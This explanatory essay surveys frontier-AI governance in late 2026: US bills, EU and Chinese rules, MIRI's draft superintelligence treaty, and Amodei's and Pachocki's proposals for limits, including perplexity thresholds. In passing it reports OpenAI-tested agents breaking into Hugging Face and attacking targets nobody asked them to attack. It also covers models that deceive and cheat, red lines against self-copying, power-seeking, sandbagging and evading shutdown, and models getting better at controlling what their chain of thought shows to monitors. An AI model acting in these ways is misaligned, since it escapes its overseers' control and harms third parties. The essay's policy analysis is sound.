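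The letter did not stop Anthropic from training models, and its American staff could legally have kept using Fable 5 to build the next model. But a ban on foreign employees slows a laboratory down, and Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### Bills in Congress since the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In one exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

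The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan as co-author. It would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, write risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An earlier draft of the package included audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

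The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No current US statute on AI provides this power. It would be a limit on development, although developers could start training without permission. The Secretary would need evidence of imminent danger, which may be hard to get if the model is only half trained.

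Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte. The original bill would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Her version would override only weaker state laws and would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

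Other proposals go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Developers already use their models to speed up research, so the bill's reach depends heavily on whether a system must meet every criterion. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

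None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and his administration has opposed binding safety mandates. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that many of the proposals will fail before the 2028 elections and gives better odds to bipartisan measures such as chip export controls.

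US chip controls restrict AI training in other countries, but American laboratories face no equivalent limit. A Chinese laboratory that can't get enough chips for a training run can't do it, even if its own government allows it. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, and that one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. In mid-November the Commerce Department also moved against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

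### China's rules on public services

China has no single AI statute. For frontier models, its main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and do not cover organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

Before launching a chatbot in China, a developer normally has to carry out a security assessment and register the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the model and can withhold registration, so the process works much like licensing, although it is formally a filing. A large part of the assessment concerns political and other prohibited content. Under 2024 guidance, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or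 harmful.

Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, followed on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft required providers to interrupt users after two hours of continuous use, bring in a human when a user talked about suicide, and get separate consent before training on users' conversations. These measures address emotional dependence more directly than most Western laws do.

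Some of these rules govern the data used in training. Developers must use lawful sources, respect copyright and obtain consent for personal information. None of the rules limits compute or ability, so a model that passed every content test could still be very good at hacking.

### The example model in each jurisdiction

Suppose the developer has finished the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run and wants to offer the model to the public worldwide. The table shows what the laws in force would require, along with New York's law, which applies from January 2027. It omits Illinois because the audit requirement, the most distinctive part of that state's law, doesn't start until 2028.

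| Jurisdiction | What the developer must file | Who can halt the model, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will; risk documentation; incident reports | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it once it is on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Nothing under SB 53, because the model is below 10^26 FLOP | Nobody under SB 53 | $1 million per violation, for larger models |
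| New York | Nothing under the RAISE Act, for the same reason | Nobody under the RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for larger models |
| US federal government | Nothing compulsory; up to 30 days' access before release if the developer volunteers and the NSA classes the model as covered | The Commerce Department has claimed the power to cut off foreign nationals through export law; it used this once, after release | Criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison for individuals, under export law |
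| China | Security assessment and registration before public launch | The internet regulator can hold back the launch or suspend the service | Depends on the law breached; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for grave misuse of personal data |

The example model is large enough to fall under the EU's strictest duties but too small to be covered by the American state laws, including California's frontier law. The EU might therefore fine its developer hundreds of millions of euros for breaching duties that those state laws would not impose.

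None of these jurisdictions requires a licence for a training run because of its size or the abilities it might produce. China's general rules on research ethics, which took effect in December 2023, come closest. An institution must get approval from an ethics committee, usually its own, before it starts certain sensitive research. For a short list of riskier projects, a government body then arranges a second review by outside experts. These projects include developing algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems where safety is at stake.

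A general-purpose language model could plausibly fall under either heading. But the list does not refer to compute, and the second review may not be required where another regulator already checks the project's ethics. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how often Chinese laboratories go through such a review before pre-training. In the United States, the developer could begin the example model's training run without telling the federal government, California or New York. In the EU, it would have to notify the Commission but could start training without waiting for a reply.

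## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Current laws allow companies to try to build superintelligence. Advocates of prohibition want states to ban it by international agreement. Their best-known text is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed. They include AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

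The statement's introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and human extinction, so people can sign because they fear gradual disempowerment, even if they don't expect AI systems to seize control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go much further, arguing in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding at all like today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), also from MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would put a ban into effect.

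Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a shorter, more political case for prohibition in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion. Some reposts wrongly credit the essay to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who is associated with the magazine.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human direction.
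3. If people lose control of one, they may never get it back, and everyone could die.
4. Competition prevents any one company or country from stopping alone.
5. States must therefore ban the development of superintelligence together.

The argument depends most on its second premise, that engineers don't know how to keep a superintelligence under human direction. If they did, there would be much less reason to fear an irreversible loss of control, and a race to build one would be far less dangerous. Someone might still want a ban for other reasons, such as preventing mass unemployment or a concentration of power.

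### Objections and replies

AI companies hardly dispute that they are aiming at superintelligence. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI is a superintelligence research company "before anything else". A better objection to prohibition is that nobody knows quite what the companies are aiming at. Donovan (2025) points out in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that it isn't clear how anyone would measure a superintelligence, or whether today's chips and models are the right technology for one.

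Part of Donovan's essay is out of date. He called language models bad at maths, but within a year a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Donovan's point about measurement still holds. Advocates can reply that if superintelligence is impossible, banning it does no harm. That reply works for a one-sentence statement but not for a treaty, which has to define the ban by something inspectors can measure and will probably catch many models that aren't superintelligent.

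Miotti supports the second premise by pointing out that engineers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and don't know how it works inside. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Scher and colleagues add that developers haven't solved easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers.

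Some AI companies hope to use AI systems about as capable as human researchers to work out how to control stronger ones. If that worked, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that it might work if companies were much more careful than they are now. But they reply that the first such systems would have to be trustworthy, or people would have to get useful work out of untrustworthy ones, and that a system capable enough to solve the problem may also be capable enough to be dangerous. This reply shows that the plan is risky, but not that it would fail.

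The premise therefore has a strong version, that control will fail, and a weak one, that nobody can show it will succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strong version, which is very hard to establish for a system that doesn't exist yet. The treaty's drafters also expect control to be very difficult, but they argue that the weak version is enough to justify a prohibition. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. These probabilities are opinions that nobody has a good way to check, but even a 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths.

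Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, accepts much of the second premise. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained AI self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He also criticised the "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. But according to TheWrap and The Free Press Journal's reports on his essay, he asks the industry to change course and doesn't call for states to ban anything. He believes companies can build technology that gives people more control over their lives.

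One objection to prohibition is that people might recover from a failure, since they usually learn from accidents with a new technology and build better defences. They have recovered from AI accidents so far, including the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Scher and colleagues answer that attacking can take far fewer resources than defending, as with biological weapons, and that attackers may get a head start even where defence eventually wins. Recovering from an attack by today's agents is also only weak evidence that people could recover from one by a system that can outthink everyone trying to stop it.

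Delaying AI development can also do irreversible harm. The day after the US midterm elections, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. Advocates of a ban reply that work on specialised medical AI could continue. That would reduce the harm, but some people might still die waiting for treatments that more capable general models would have found sooner.

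The fourth premise is too strong if it means companies never hold back. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. But the company later released a restricted version, and its competitors carried on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the ban elsewhere, they think the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

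Some politicians want to win the race to superintelligence rather than stop it. Representative Ritchie Torres told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower and set the rules for everyone else, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the same hearing that this was "humanity against time" rather than a normal race between two nations. Torres's argument assumes that the winner will control its superintelligence. If nobody can, winning would not bring that power, so this geopolitical disagreement also depends largely on the second premise.

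The four premises also don't prove that states should prohibit development now. Even if all four are true, states could let development continue until AI gets closer to the danger point. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so states have to stop well before that point. This is a fifth premise, and it explains much of the disagreement between people who want prohibition now and people who want conditional limits.

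### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft treats any project that exceeds the compute limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
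| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The example model's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is 36 times the main ceiling. Its developer needed 16,000 chips for 66 days to train it, and would have reached the ceiling in less than two days. At 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the mixture-of-experts version falls below the EU's threshold but would still be illegal.

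If the developer had finished the example model before the treaty took effect, people could keep using it. But nobody could train it further with more than 10^23 FLOP, or about 0.3% of the original compute. Under EU guidelines, another company could use 120 times that much compute before it took on the duties of a model's provider.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below what the best developers were already using. They count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

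To make the ceilings enforceable, the draft controls where people can keep AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the treaty's technical body. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so breaking the main ceiling with a smaller, undeclared cluster would be impractical.

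Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, but inspectors would check that nobody used the chips for prohibited training. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. States outside the treaty would normally receive no AI chips.

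A ceiling on compute gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching the example model would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 4 × 10^24 after two and 1.3 × 10^24 after three. Its equal would fit under the ceiling after t years, where

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3^t = 10^24, so t = ln 36 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.3 years

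The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

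This is probably the hardest part of the draft for a democracy to accept. Scher and colleagues point to a US law that treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private person comes up with it. But American courts have never settled whether that law violates freedom of speech. The drafters admit that governments could abuse their powers to track chips and researchers, but argue that the current path is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

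If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would let them sabotage or bomb its data centres, whether or not it had joined the treaty. Members would agree not to retaliate against a properly limited attack. A state outside the treaty would have made no such promise and could reasonably see the bombing as an act of war.

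A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states could attack its data centres after it left if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a repeat of what North Korea did when it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

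The exit terms seem hard to enforce against the United States or China, since each would have a veto on the treaty's governing council. Under one option mentioned in the proposal, the two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. Neither country seems likely to accept that at present.

One of the draft treaty's technical assumptions looks dated. In August 2025, its drafters thought that existing models weren't obviously good enough at AI research to bring superintelligence much closer just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Developers now use their best models to automate parts of AI research, so a treaty signed today would probably also have to control what existing models do. Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive.

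They also accept that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this. Miotti answers that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison gives some hope for diplomacy, but non-proliferation didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but if advocates of prohibition are right about superintelligence, the world might not survive a single failure to prevent it.

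### Red lines and the 2026 deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines for AI and have them in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It is sometimes confused with a call to ban superintelligence. Its more than 200 signatories included ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

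The call doesn't name the red lines. An earlier statement, which many of the same people signed, proposed banning AI systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or deliberately underperform in tests. Rules like these forbid particular behaviour and don't necessarily limit how capable a model may be. If the example model did none of these things, its developer could keep it and start training one ten times larger, whereas the MIRI draft would make both training runs illegal.

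States could agree on red lines more easily than on a ban on superintelligence, because a government that wants powerful AI can still oppose AI that copies itself onto other people's servers. But inspectors may discover that a model crosses a red line only after someone has built it. A strict enough red line, such as one that stopped AI systems from improving themselves, could also come close to a ban on superintelligence.

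As of late November 2026, states have not made the agreement, and with about five weeks left they will almost certainly miss the deadline. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still calling for red lines in September, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 21 September, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing and a possible UN institution that would act when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. But their statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports.

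The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Even if they do, the framework could arrive up to eleven months after the red-lines deadline, and it could easily contain no red lines.

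### Support in Congress and among the public

Ansari wants a ban and a pause at the top of the Democrats' agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Her party doesn't take control of Congress until January, but after Wang published his essay, she said that action couldn't wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was an original sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

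The bill's temporary pause would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The example model is well above that threshold, so its developer couldn't train or fine-tune it, or release it if it wasn't already on the market, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison.

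The permanent ban would also extend beyond superintelligence to systems with what the bill treats as warning signs, such as evading shutdown, according to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01. The bill would also require the US government to seek an international agreement on AI safety standards. Such an agreement matters because a ban in one country would not solve the problem described in the fourth premise.

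The public seems to favour a ban, at least when pollsters describe it in general terms. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it published its statement. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that 64% agreed with the institute's position and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% combines people who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable with people who thought nobody should ever develop it.

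An organisation that campaigns for a ban commissioned this poll, and the wording probably increased agreement, since few people will say they want AI developed before it is safe. Many of those who agreed might also be satisfied with conditional limits, and the result doesn't show how many would accept a ban on AI research or the bombing of a foreign data centre. The local ballots held on the day of the midterms don't show this either. Most voters opposed AI data centres, but Tom's Hardware attributes much of the hostility to electricity bills and noise.

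## The case for limits that lift when safety conditions are met

Many advocates of conditional limits worry about losing control of AI as much as supporters of prohibition do, but they would let development continue up to agreed thresholds. They think that researchers need capable models to learn how to control them, and that a ban would give up too many benefits in medicine and science. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI backed versions of conditional limits in autumn 2026.

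### If-then commitments

The basic form of such a limit is a conditional promise. If a model has ability X, the developer will delay its release, and if necessary its development, until safeguard Y is ready.

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, gives an example of a limit that lifts when safeguards are in place. A model reaches the "tripwire" when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological or similar weapon. The developer must then ensure that determined users reliably fail to get this advice from the released model, and must store the model's weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

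Suppose the example model falls short of the tripwire, so its developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. A successor trained with four times the compute might cross it. If that happened before the developer had secured its servers, the developer would have weights it had promised not to store. According to the primer, developers are therefore expected to pause once tests show a model getting close to the tripwire. An if-then commitment can thus limit development, but it limits only release if the safeguard concerns only customers' access.

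Companies began adopting such policies in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, set out safety levels loosely modelled on US government rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. In the version the Carnegie Endowment describes, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024, and sixteen companies promised in Seoul that month to write their own.

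Companies soon acted on some of the thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft of its weights and against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and began preparing safeguards for the full threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects that companies mostly set these thresholds themselves, whereas food and drug manufacturers can't be the sole judges of their own products' safety. The paper calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a margin for error because the tests are uncertain.

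The main advantage of an if-then commitment is that people can accept it without agreeing on how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models next year wants the safeguard ready, while someone who expects them in 2060 expects the promise to require nothing of them for decades. But this makes early agreement weak evidence of what companies will do later. A company that expects the danger to be distant finds out how much it has promised only when its own model reaches the threshold and a competitor's is about to.

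### Amodei's plan to slow down

The proposals of 2026 try to address competition by getting several companies to slow down or stop together. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase and linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he asks companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly.

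Amodei gives two reasons. First, AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, and he thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, he was alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6–12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

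His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
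3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wants companies to set standards voluntarily while legislators work on laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States.

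The plan would limit how fast models improve rather than how capable they can become. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. This is a loose conditional limit, because "adequate" could mean two weeks or two years.

Amodei says that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, which gives researchers something to study. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to people who ask what a slowdown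 is for, but it also implies that stopping earlier would have taught researchers less, which supporters of prohibition would dispute.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation to carry out the plan. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development generally and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

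### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a fixed threshold. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Then they could continue to the next limit.

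The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Altman endorsed the proposal and called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". According to Mint, he also thinks a discussion of perplexity could further the aims of the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement on the limits as of 23 November.

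Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. A monitor, often another AI model, checks those steps for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Monitoring works only if the model needs to write down its reasoning and can't easily disguise it.

Both conditions seem to be weakening. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. They call these abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring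 to get harder as models improve. If they are right, falling perplexity is a sign that chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the main safety tools, is becoming less effective, which is a good reason to tie a limit to perplexity.

Pachocki believes agreement is urgent because he thinks AI-driven research could set off a rapid series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and that safety work probably wouldn't keep up, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But he doesn't want everyone to stop today. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

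### What perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To measure perplexity, engineers take a text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then calculate:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the recorded probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability.

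Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.040. The exponential of 1.040 is about 2.83, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would score 100,000.

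OpenAI reports the average before taking the exponential, which would be 1.04 in this example. This average is called the log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, and pre-training is meant to reduce it. The table converts the figures Free Press Journal gives from Pachocki's essay, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as developers usually do. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

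| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Pachocki expects transformative abilities but doesn't know which |

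These differences look small for such large changes in ability, partly because most tokens are easy to predict. Any decent model predicts "America" after "the United States of", so a better model gains most on the few tokens that require knowledge or reasoning. Suppose one token in 50 is the answer to a calculation. A weak model gives the right answer a probability of 1%, a stronger one gives it 90%, and they predict all other tokens equally well. The stronger model's log-perplexity is lower by only (ln 90) ÷ 50, or 0.09, which is slightly more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

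This is also why lower perplexity tends to go with greater ability. Working out what a computer program does helps to predict its next line, and following a proof helps to predict its last line. Any skill that helps to predict the text should lower perplexity, so nobody has to choose in advance which skills to test.

But the link is too loose to show what a model can do at a given score. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on it. Mowshowitz also points out that almost everything about these models improves over time, so lower perplexity may not have caused the jump in mathematics at 0.76.

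### Perplexity as a regulatory threshold

A perplexity limit has some advantages. Unlike a compute ceiling, it doesn't get looser as training methods improve, because a more efficient method reaches it sooner. Developers can also measure perplexity during a training run. If the example model reached the limit after 50 of its 66 days, its developer could stop there, without waiting for a finished model and months of tests. Developers can also estimate the final score in advance. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller training runs.

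Comparing companies is harder because they split text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1/64. Suppose a competitor's model gives the text the same probability, but its tokeniser, the software that splits the text, divides it into six tokens. The two models predict the text equally well, yet the competitor's perplexity is 2 and the original model's is 2.83. If the legal limit were 2.5, only the competitor's model would have crossed it.

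This problem already exists. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a comparison that ignores this would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. A probability of 1/64 equals six bits, so if the text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.5.

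The choice of test text is a bigger problem. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A company that trains mostly on code would probably score better on this test than one that trains mostly on biology papers, even if the biology model were more dangerous. Outsiders also can't check the scores without OpenAI's private code. Microsoft could, because OpenAI gave it permission and the two companies use the same tokeniser. Suleyman reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator would need its own secret text that covers many subjects, and would have to replace it if it leaked.

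The test text could leak into the training data. A model trained on it can partly memorise it and will then score a lower perplexity than its general ability would produce. On an ordinary test, this helps the developer by making the model look better than it is, but under a perplexity limit it would make the developer stop too early, so companies would have a good reason to keep the test text out.

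They would also have a reason to score badly on purpose. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about, for example by leaving anything resembling the test text out of pre-training and adding it later. Manheim replies that pre-training perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be trivial. Evaluators with access to training records, as in Amodei's plan, would have some chance of catching the sabotage.

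Perplexity's worst weakness is that it misses much of what happens after pre-training. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. Likewise, a model that can search the web and run programs can do more than the same model without those tools, but its perplexity on the test text doesn't change.

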